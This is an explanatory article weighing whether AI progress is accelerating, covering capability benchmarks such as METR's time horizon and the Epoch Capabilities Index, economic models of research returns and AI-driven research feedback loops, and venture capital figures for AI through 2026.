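# Is AI progress accelerating? The evidence from funding, talent and policy

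## What it would mean for AI progress to accelerate

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement in the range of tasks that AI systems can do and in how well they do them. During the 2020s, investors put large sums into the field, researchers moved into it, and governments began to treat it as a matter of economic and security policy. Many people infer from these changes that AI's capabilities must be improving faster and faster.

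That argument joins three claims. The concentration claim is that a rising share of capital, researchers and policy attention goes to AI, or to a few AI companies. The acceleration claim is that AI capabilities are improving at a rising rate. The causal claim is that the concentration of resources produced the acceleration. Someone can accept any one claim and still doubt the others. For example, funding could rise while progress stays steady, or progress could speed up because of an idea that needed little of the money.

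The meaning of "hype" also depends on the claim. Hype about concentration would mean that the resources going into AI are smaller than they look, because companies announce investments they never make, employers relabel existing jobs as AI jobs, or governments publish strategies without budgets. Overpriced shares are not evidence of this kind of hype, since money can move into AI and still earn a poor return.

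Claims of acceleration would be hype if test scores were rising faster than useful ability, or if people were describing steady progress as if it were speeding up. Scores have outpaced ability before. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models had passed human performance on a reading comprehension test by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks. In his November 2026 commentary *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam attributes the gap to test design, because tests that a machine can mark favour clear-cut problems over the messier ones common in everyday work.

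People who exaggerate how much funding drives AI progress would credit it with gains that had another source, such as a new training method that a small team could have found. They could also mistake an effect of progress for its cause, since better models attract investors.

### How a model gets better

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Researchers often use a simple rule to identify them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), for example, tracks the models that set a new record for capability when they were released. Most of these are large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and can write, answer questions and program.

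Developers can improve such a model by using more training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. They can also raise algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability a given amount of compute yields. Ho and colleagues measure gains in efficiency by how much less compute is needed to reach the same level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the operations, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

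Reinforcement learning (RL) has been important to recent AI progress. Developers let a model attempt a task, score the attempts, and adjust the model so that the better ones become more likely. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, explains that RL has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. RL is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction, because the attempts are harder to score.

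Developers have used RL to build reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), heavier use of RL, models that write out their reasoning, and more computing at the time of answering all arrived within the same few months. A claim that "reasoning models" changed the pace of progress is therefore a claim about all of these changes together.

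### How researchers measure capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that a benchmark stays useful for one to three years. After that it is "saturated", meaning the best models score near the maximum and the test can no longer tell them apart. A harder benchmark then replaces it, but the new scores do not continue the old series. Researchers have two main ways to build a longer series.

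One measure is the time horizon, from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that took people from about a second to 30 hours. In one three-second task, the model has to identify which of four files is a shell script. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a program that tests trading strategies on past data run much faster.

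The procedure has three steps. Kwa and colleagues first paid skilled professionals to do the tasks and timed them, which took more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours. (For 21 tasks they had no human times and used their own estimates.) They then ran each model about eight times on each task. Finally they fitted a curve for each model:

*P*(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time that people need for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so the time horizon is the length of task that the model is expected to complete half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons were four to six times shorter when they required 80% success instead.

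A two-hour time horizon therefore does not mean that the model works for two hours or that it can do whatever a person does in two hours. The measure also depends on who is timed and on the kind of work. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own code to make the same repairs to it. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, and error bars of roughly a factor of two in each direction. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America.

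The other long series is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks. The idea is to work out how hard each benchmark is from the models that took several of them. If a model does well on test A and badly on test B, B is probably harder, and a second model that took only B can then find its place relative to a third that took only A. Ho and colleagues write the relation as:

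score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When α is 1, a model scores 50% if its capability equals the difficulty, about 73% if its capability is one unit higher, and about 88% if it is two units higher. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The live index uses 41, according to Epoch AI.

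Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers are arbitrary, so a score means nothing on its own, and 150 is not "15% better" than 130. But the differences between scores are meant to be comparable, and Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

That intention rests on the assumption that every benchmark follows an S-curve of the same basic shape. The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues say that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. If test-makers add many hard tests of the skills that developers are training, the index could climb faster without a matching change in general ability. A single number also hides differences in what each model is good at. In the same data, Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that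 involves images, than would be expected from their overall scores. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI, which also covers its unreleased models.

### Acceleration depends on the scale

AI progress accelerates when its rate rises on a stated scale. The choice of scale matters because the same history can show acceleration on one scale and a steady rate on another.

Suppose a model series has a time horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every seven months. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year, so it reaches 3.3 hours after one year, 10.8 after two and about 35 after three. The yearly gains are 2.3 hours, then 7.5, then about 25, so the line on a chart measured in hours curves steeply upward. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height, the same figures form a straight line because the series adds 1.7 doublings every year.

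Suppose instead that the doubling time drops from seven months to four. The horizon then doubles three times a year instead of 1.7 times, which is eightfold annual growth. Progress accelerates on both scales, because the curve in hours steepens and the straight line on the logarithmic scale bends upward. The bend on the logarithmic scale is much more informative than the upward curve in hours, which any steady exponential would produce.

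Another reason not to treat hours as a direct measure of capability is that each doubling adds as many hours as all earlier progress combined. By that measure, going from a five-hour horizon to a ten-hour one would be as big an advance as everything from the first computers to the five-hour model, and few people would describe the history of AI that way.

On most charts, the ECI appears to grow less sharply than the time horizon, and much of the difference comes from the scale of the axis. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score predicts the logarithm of its time horizon fairly well (an *R*² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). By Epoch AI's estimate, a five-point gain in the ECI corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. At that rate, a steady gain of ten points a year would be a straight line on an ECI chart, while the time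 horizon would quadruple each year and curve upward on a linear axis.

Raw percentages can mislead in the opposite direction, making progress look slower than it is. A model family that scores 90%, then 95%, then 97.5% gains fewer points each time but halves its errors at every step.

For these reasons Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon before testing whether progress has been faster than a straight line. Ho and colleagues look for a break in the line and divide the slope after it by the slope before it, so a ratio of 2 means that the pace of progress has doubled. In simulations, this method usually detected a doubling of pace within two or three months under moderate noise, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the cases with no acceleration. A break found this way therefore needs support from other evidence before it can be relied on.

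Progress may also speed up once and then continue at the new, higher rate, which would appear on a chart as two straight lines joined at a kink. The popular argument depends on the stronger claim that progress keeps speeding up, which would appear as a line that keeps bending upward. On a logarithmic chart of time horizons, such a curve could mean that the doubling time keeps shrinking, so that growth is faster than exponential. The two shapes can be hard to tell apart with only a few years of data, but they lead to very different forecasts.

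### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Dollars, staff and chips are inputs to AI research. Its outputs are better models and methods. Outcomes come later and include the number of people using the models, the revenue they bring in and the changes they make to ordinary work. None of these reliably measures the others. A company's revenue can grow quickly because its sales team reached new customers with last year's model, and a much better model can go unused while firms work out what to do with it. Spending is an especially imprecise measure of research, since a data centre may serve paying customers instead of training models.

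The popular argument also tends to confuse the level of an input with its growth rate. If a company spends $10 billion on training one year, $20 billion the next and $40 billion the year after, its spending rises by a larger sum each year, but the growth rate stays at 100%. The effect on capability depends on how spending translates into capability. In the model that Ho and colleagues use, every doubling of training compute adds the same fixed amount to an AI system's capability score. If compute prices and methods stay the same, the company's capability score therefore rises by the same amount each year. For capability to accelerate, compute would have to grow at a rising rate, or algorithmic efficiency would have to improve faster than before.

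METR relied on this distinction when it examined Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that "an acceleration in the scaling of training compute" did not cause the faster progress it found there. This rules out only faster growth in compute as the cause, and leaves open how much compute Anthropic added.

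A few companies hold much of the evidence that would settle such questions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledges in a post quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* that most research happens in the leading laboratories, so outsiders struggle to judge how fast it is moving. Even invited outsiders face limits on what they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Public records are easier to check, but each kind bears on only part of the argument.

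| Kind of evidence | Claim it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Economic theory of research | Causal: when more inputs would bring faster progress | Whether those conditions hold in AI |
| Financial, workforce and policy records | Concentration | Whether models improved as a result |
| Benchmark series, including the ECI and the time horizon | Acceleration | The cause, and how far scores carry over to ordinary work |
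| Comparisons of resources with results | Causal | Other changes that happened at the same time |
| Internal company data | Acceleration within one company, and how much AI tools contributed to it | Other companies, and whatever the company withholds |
| Trials, adoption and revenue | Acceleration, as a check on test scores | Delays between a better model and its use |

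## How money and researchers turn into progress, in theory

Economists use an idea production function to relate research inputs and existing knowledge to the rate of new discoveries. The standard version, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, is:

d*A*/d*t* = θ · *L*^λ · *A*^φ

Here *A* is the stock of knowledge and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it grows. In work on AI, *A* usually stands for algorithmic efficiency. *L* is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets how productive research is overall.

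The exponent λ measures how much the rate of discovery rises when more researchers are added. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make discoveries twice as fast. In practice, some researchers duplicate each other's work and others have to wait for a colleague's results, so λ is probably below 1. If λ is 0.5, a company that doubles its research staff gets about 41% more discoveries a year (2^0.5 ≈ 1.41), and it would have to quadruple its staff to double its discoveries.

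The exponent φ shows how existing knowledge affects the search for more. Past discoveries give researchers better tools, but they also use up the easiest ideas. When φ is below 1, each 1% improvement takes more research than the one before, which economists describe as ideas getting harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples from AI. Developers removed duplicated text from their training data, and they corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both steps brought large gains that developers can't repeat.

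### Why steady progress needs more and more researchers

Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives the growth rate of knowledge, *g*:

*g* = θ · *L*^λ · *A*^(φ − 1)

With φ below 1, the exponent on *A* is negative. If the number of researchers stays the same, knowledge keeps growing, but at a falling rate. To hold the rate steady, the number of researchers has to grow fast enough to cancel the fall. If *n* is the growth rate of researchers, the two effects balance when:

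*g* = *n* · λ / (1 − φ)

The fraction λ / (1 − φ) is the return to research, or the number of times knowledge doubles for each doubling of research effort. If the return is 1 and a field adds 10% more researchers every year, knowledge also grows by 10% a year. For progress to keep accelerating, the growth rate of researchers, *n*, has to keep rising, for example from 10% to 15% and then to 20%.

A single wave of hiring speeds up progress only for a while. Suppose that λ and φ are both 0.5 and that a field doubles its previously constant staff. Progress immediately becomes 41% faster, but the growth rate then declines as the easier ideas run out. By the time knowledge has doubled, the growth rate has fallen back to its level before the hiring.

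Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for this pattern in a range of industries, products and firms, and report that they found it everywhere. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Keeping up that doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, an increase of about 7% a year over roughly four decades. According to the blog Nintil, Böeing and Hünermund (2020) later applied the same method outside the United States and reached a similar result.

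Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". By its count, chip density has doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, so the next doubling takes chips from about 32 million times their original density to 64 million times. Unsurprisingly, that step takes more people than the first doubling did. (The post puts the increase in researchers at 25-fold, above the published figure.) The point about scale is fair, but a company that wants another doubling must still pay for the extra researchers.

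The same numbers also show that ideas can get harder to find while research still yields large gains. An 18-fold increase in research effort is about 4.2 doublings. If density doubled 25 times over the same period, the return to research was about six doublings of density for each doubling of effort.

Money affects *L* only through what it buys, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates growth in research effort as growth in spending minus growth in input prices. If investors double the money available for salaries and companies use it to outbid each other for the same people, salaries double and research effort stays the same.

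Counting researchers also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli calls this implausible in AI, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If that is right, counting researchers overstates how much a rush of newcomers adds to research.

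### What extra compute buys

AI companies also spend money on compute, which can improve a model without any new idea. In Ho and colleagues' model, a system's score on the ECI rises with the logarithm of its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues fitted a line to Epoch AI's data and found that the score rises about 4.5 points each time compute doubles. They also cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

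Suppose that compute grows fivefold every year and methods stay the same. The index then rises in a straight line, by about 10.5 points a year. The slope is proportional to the logarithm of the growth factor, so doubling it takes 25-fold growth each year. Doubling it again takes 625-fold growth.

| Yearly growth in compute | ECI points gained per year | Compute after three years, relative to the start |
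|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | about 10.5 | 125 times |
| 25-fold | about 21 | 15,625 times |
| 625-fold | about 42 | 244 million times |

Better algorithms can provide some of the increase, since in this model efficiency multiplies compute. But doubling the slope still requires squaring the annual growth factor of the two combined. If efficiency already triples each year while compute grows fivefold, their combined growth is 15-fold a year, and doubling the slope takes 225-fold growth a year.

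A rising share of investment can do even less. Suppose that AI's share of a fixed pool of capital rises from 30% to 80%, and that developers spend all of the extra money on compute at unchanged prices. Their compute would grow 2.7-fold, a one-time gain equal to about seven months of growth at a fivefold annual rate. Moving the last 20% of the pool into AI would add less than two months of growth, and then the share could not rise further.

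Such a shift could still look like acceleration for a time. If it took two years and added to fivefold yearly growth, progress would run about 30% faster during those two years and then return to its earlier pace. A chart ending in the second year would show progress speeding up, and readers could easily expect the faster pace to continue. AI funding can also keep increasing after its share of capital has levelled off if the total pool of capital grows.

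### Whether compute and researchers can replace each other

A company cannot always add chips and researchers at the same rate, because one may be scarce while the other is available. How much this matters depends on whether more of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this. They replace *L* in the idea production function with a combination of research compute and human or AI labour, then estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, which describes how companies change the mix when relative prices change. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and companies increase their compute per researcher by more than 1%, the elasticity is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits the gains from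 adding more of the other. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra compute.

Whitfill and Wu used records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. They got opposite results from two versions of the model. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, so compute and researchers looked like strong substitutes. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models, the elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make researchers and large experiments close to perfect complements.

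The answers differ because the price of compute and the cost of an experiment moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper, and companies bought more of it per researcher, as they would if compute and researchers were substitutes. But frontier models grew so quickly that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company's research compute was always one third of its training compute. They took that ratio from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate from Epoch AI, in which 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If the true ratio was constant, using the wrong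 one would matter little, because it would shift every observation by the same proportion. If the true ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the one based on experiments could be "badly wrong".

### When AI systems do the research

The number of human researchers grows slowly because people take years to train. AI systems that could do research would change this, since a developer could run as many copies as its chips allow. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies.

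Whitfill and Wu write research labour as the number of human researchers plus the number of AI copies, and the second term is proportional to *A*. Once the copies far outnumber the people, *L* is roughly proportional to *A*. If compute is not a bottleneck, the idea production function becomes:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(λ + φ)

The growth rate of *A* then rises with *A* whenever λ + φ is above 1. This is the feedback condition, which is equivalent to a return to research above 1. If λ + φ is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 13% less time than the one before. If it is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer, so progress slows even though AI systems do the research.

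Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, build on this condition in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They start from a future in which AI systems do all AI research. Better software would let the same chips do more research, which would improve the software again, so progress might accelerate with no new chips or staff. Historical estimates, including Eth and Davidson's own, suggest that φ is below 1. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this means that AI software would not keep accelerating with a constant human staff. Forethought's case therefore depends on AI systems enlarging the research workforce.

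A shortage of compute for experiments could defeat the software argument. If compute and labour are complements, adding AI researchers without adding chips eventually stops helping. The feedback condition then becomes φ > 1. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because it implies that a constant human staff could also have set off runaway progress. Supporters of the argument can reply that good researchers need fewer experiments, since they choose them more carefully and test ideas on small models first.

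Efficiency gains may also depend on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who estimate that training efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If new methods work only on ever larger runs, a software loop with a fixed number of chips will stall. But developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were scaling up. If their chip supply were fixed, they would have a reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs.

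AI copies can duplicate each other's work just as people do, and some experiments can't start until others finish, however many copies are available. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an Epoch AI report in which Phil Trammell concludes that limits on parallel work could delay a runaway even after AI systems have taken over research.

### What happens before full automation

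Forethought starts from a future with full automation, which makes its argument hard to test against current data. Tadepalli drops that assumption and models AI research as many tasks, some share of which AI systems can do. Capability improvements raise that share, and efficiency improvements let each chip do more work on the tasks AI systems can already do.

Runaway progress requires both efficiency and capability to improve. If only efficiency improves, people still have to do the tasks that AI can't, and their pace limits overall progress. Under Tadepalli's assumption about how easily one task can substitute for another, AI systems that could do half of the tasks would raise research output at most sixfold, even with unlimited compute. At 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the chips supply the same amount of labour but have to spread it over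 more tasks, so each task gets less.

Tadepalli estimates separate returns for improvements in capability and efficiency, and a runaway requires both to exceed 1. The return for capability is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, based on the growth in METR's time horizon and data on how long research tasks take people. The return for efficiency is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. A runaway occurred in 49% of simulations that varied all the uncertain inputs.

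That 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. When Tadepalli sorted the simulations by that rate, a runaway occurred in none of the slowest fifth and in 85% of the fastest fifth. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, and including them would probably lower the 49%.

### Whether the loops are strong enough now

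Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration without growth in staff or compute. In their model, it does if the product of three numbers is above 1.

The first number is the return to research. They set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year while the staff and chips of the leading companies have also roughly tripled. The second is the proportional increase in research effort that comes from one extra ECI point. The third is the response of the ECI to algorithmic efficiency. They assume that efficiency affects capability in the same way as compute, so they use the slope of 6.5 again. The condition is therefore:

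1 × (increase in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

To meet the condition, one extra point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet it if switching from the older model to the newer one made its research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI tools helped engineers. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes human work, which is only one input to research, so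 the gain in research as a whole would be smaller.

However, 9% is an average over 16 points, and the effect of each point is probably rising. The paper points out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The latest few points may therefore have been worth more than 9% each.

The result is also sensitive to the first number. Cunningham and colleagues list a newer estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which puts the growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. With that figure and no other changes, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the estimate of 9% would be high enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported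 in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months.

For these reasons, the calculation is more useful for identifying which numbers matter than for judging whether a runaway has begun. In a July note for METR (2026), two researchers who co-wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

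A loop below the threshold can still make progress faster. At 9% per point, the product of the three numbers is about 0.6. If a company hires enough people to raise its research effort by 10%, the resulting improvement in its models adds about another 6%. The improvement from that adds 3.6%, and the total increase approaches 25%. The loop makes the company's hiring more effective, but its progress keeps accelerating only if something outside the loop keeps accelerating too.

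### Limits on what AI researchers can contribute

Early gains from AI systems may come from the easiest parts of research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that can pick only the low-hanging fruit. The robot works cheaply until it has cleared the lower branches, and then people have to pick the rest.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, according to The Decoder. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took them about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500. It then let six AI models work on an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 each for computing. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report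 that their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. This supports the apple-picking model for one task, although METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. Better agents might find improvements that these agents missed.

If AI systems speed up only some parts of research, the remaining parts limit the overall gain. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute. If AI systems improved one until it used almost no compute, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

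They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which help with the rest of the economy. AI systems might improve rapidly at coding, mathematics and optimisation while making ordinary progress on messier work. Progress would then be accelerating only in narrow capabilities. However, a system that optimises algorithms might also discover ways for models to learn from much less data, and the gains could then spread to broad capabilities.

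### The loop that runs through money

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a funding feedback loop. Better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more compute, which produces better models. This loop does not require AI systems to do any research.

The slope of 6.5 also gives a rough threshold for this loop. If training compute grows in proportion to a company's budget, the loop sustains an acceleration by itself when one extra ECI point raises the budget by more than about 15%. This is the version of the popular argument that works in theory, because money then causes progress, which brings in money at a rising rate.

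It would still face physical and economic limits. Companies cannot forever increase their spending faster than the economy grows, and new data centres need power and permission to build. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to an Economist report that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Nobody has yet measured how much an extra point of capability adds to an AI company's budget. Revenue at the leading companies has grown about threefold a year, but investors still fund much of their spending. Those investors respond to what they expect future models to do as well as to what current models can do.

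## Financial records of the capital moving into AI

Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in return for shares. Several organisations track these deals, and their counts are the most detailed public record of how much capital goes to AI companies.

Venture capital totals leave out a large part of the money going into AI. They exclude the capital expenditure (capex) of companies such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which pay for data centres out of their own profits and borrowing. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* cites an experimental estimate that AI-related investment in the European Union, including spending inside companies and governments, could have reached €294 billion in 2023. By the OECD's calculation, that was about 2.4 times what venture investors put into AI companies worldwide that year.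 AI's share of venture capital is therefore a poor guide to its share of all investment.

### AI's share of venture capital

By the OECD's count, AI companies' share of the world's venture capital rose from 30% in 2022 to 61% in 2025, mostly because investment in other companies fell. Venture capital outside AI dropped by about 69% between 2021 and 2025, from roughly $550 billion to $168 billion. AI companies raised $257.3 billion in 2021, $123.6 billion in 2023 and $258.7 billion in 2025. The OECD does not adjust these figures for inflation, so in real terms AI companies received less in 2025 than in 2021. It links the 2021 peak to the pandemic, when investors backed remote work and telemedicine.

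Other counts give AI a smaller share of the 2025 total. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, puts it at 53%, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Spadek o jedną trzecią rok do roku*. Crunchbase, a startup database company, puts it at roughly 50%, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Numbers That Should Worry Everyone*.

Most of the gap between the OECD's and WIPO's AI shares comes from what each counts as venture capital. Their figures for the money that went to AI are similar, at about $259 billion for the OECD and $270 billion for WIPO, but their totals are $427 billion and $510 billion. Dividing the OECD's AI figure by WIPO's total lowers the share from 61% to 51%. The two counts could still include different AI companies, even though their AI totals are similar. The OECD uses categories from the data firm Preqin and adds an automated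 search for keywords in company descriptions, which could pick up a business that merely advertises itself as AI.

In the third quarter of 2026, Crunchbase counted $102 billion in AI funding and the data firm CB Insights counted $103 billion. AI's share of all funding was 64% in Crunchbase's data but 55% in CB Insights' data, because CB Insights had a larger total. Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of the CB Insights data, lists Liverpool FC, a football club, among Europe's largest fundraisers that quarter, with $2.2 billion.

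AI's share also depends on the region measured. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), a joint report by a data company and the American venture investors' trade association, puts it at 86% for the first half of 2026. The report covers only the United States, where the AI companies with the largest rounds are based. WIPO's worldwide figure for the same months is 77%.

| Count | Region and period | All venture capital | AI companies | AI share |
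|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | World, 2025 | $427bn | $259bn | 61% |
| WIPO, from Rzeczpospolita | World, 2025 | $510bn | $270bn | 53% |
| Crunchbase, from AlgeriaTech | World, first quarter of 2026 | $297bn | about $238bn | 80% |
| PitchBook-NVCA | United States, first half of 2026 | $413bn | $356bn | 86% |
| Crunchbase, from Rzeczpospolita | World, third quarter of 2026 | $159bn | $102bn | 64% |
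| CB Insights, from Kommersant | World, third quarter of 2026 | $187bn | $103bn | 55% |

### Whether the growth rate is rising

A rising share is weak evidence of acceleration, which depends on how fast the amount of money grows. The growth rates below are calculated from PitchBook-NVCA's yearly US figures, which go back to 2016.

| Year | AI companies | Growth on the year before | All other companies | AI share |
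|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $12.3bn | | $71.4bn | 15% |
| 2017 | $16.1bn | 31% | $77.6bn | 17% |
| 2018 | $29.9bn | 86% | $119.8bn | 20% |
| 2019 | $38.3bn | 28% | $118.0bn | 25% |
| 2020 | $49.8bn | 30% | $126.3bn | 28% |
| 2021 | $121.2bn | 143% | $237.4bn | 34% |
| 2022 | $84.1bn | −31% | $152.5bn | 36% |
| 2023 | $70.6bn | −16% | $95.6bn | 42% |
| 2024 | $115.8bn | 64% | $99.4bn | 54% |
| 2025 | $209.0bn | 80% | $110.2bn | 65% |
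| 2026, first half | $355.9bn | | $56.8bn | 86% |

AI's share of funding rose every year, even in 2022 and 2023, when funding for AI companies fell by a total of 42%, so the share alone does not show whether AI funding is growing. OpenAI released ChatGPT during this slump, in late 2022, which suggests that models can keep improving while funding falls.

Venture funding for AI in the United States has accelerated since 2023, growing 64% in 2024 and 80% in 2025. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that AI accounted for 82.7% of the $515.8 billion that American startups raised in the first nine months of 2026. That is about $427 billion, twice the total for all of 2025. However, growth was even faster in 2021, and two years of decline followed.

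These figures also change after publication. The yearbook from the trade association behind the report (NVCA, 2026) puts AI's share of American venture funding in 2024 at 50.9%, three percentage points lower than the series above. The OECD notes that data firms often add deals late, especially small ones. AI's share of funding in the latest quarter may therefore fall a little as the firms add small deals.

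Venture funding outside AI has been fairly stable since 2023. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, American companies outside AI will raise about $114 billion that year, slightly more than in 2025. The recent AI boom seems to have brought new money into venture investing rather than taken money from other startups.

Much of the extra money probably came from investors other than traditional venture funds. According to NVCA, American venture funds raised $67 billion from their own backers in 2025, the least in nine years, while startups received $320 billion. Some of the difference would have come from funds raised earlier. The OECD lists corporations, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds among the other possible investors. In a commentary for PitchBook-NVCA, J.P. Morgan compares large stakes in frontier AI companies to infrastructure finance, because investors commit very large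 sums for a long time.

### The effect of a few very large rounds

In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion, Anthropic $30.6 billion and xAI $20 billion, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2026). KPMG also lists Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company. AlgeriaTech's *What the Crunchbase numbers actually show* separates companies that raised at least $16 billion from the other 5,996 in the quarter, which implies that Waymo raised about $16 billion.

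Together the four companies raised about $189 billion, nearly two thirds of Crunchbase's total for the quarter. AI's share of the total was 80%, but it falls to about 45% if all four are excluded and about 66% if only OpenAI's round is. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) gives a worldwide total of $330.9 billion and a previous record of $210.8 billion, from late 2021. Without OpenAI's round, KPMG's total would be about $209 billion, just below that record.

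American venture funding was also concentrated in a few companies. The first-quarter edition of PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026) reports that five companies received $195.6 billion. That was 73% of the American total for the quarter, which GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* puts at $267.2 billion.

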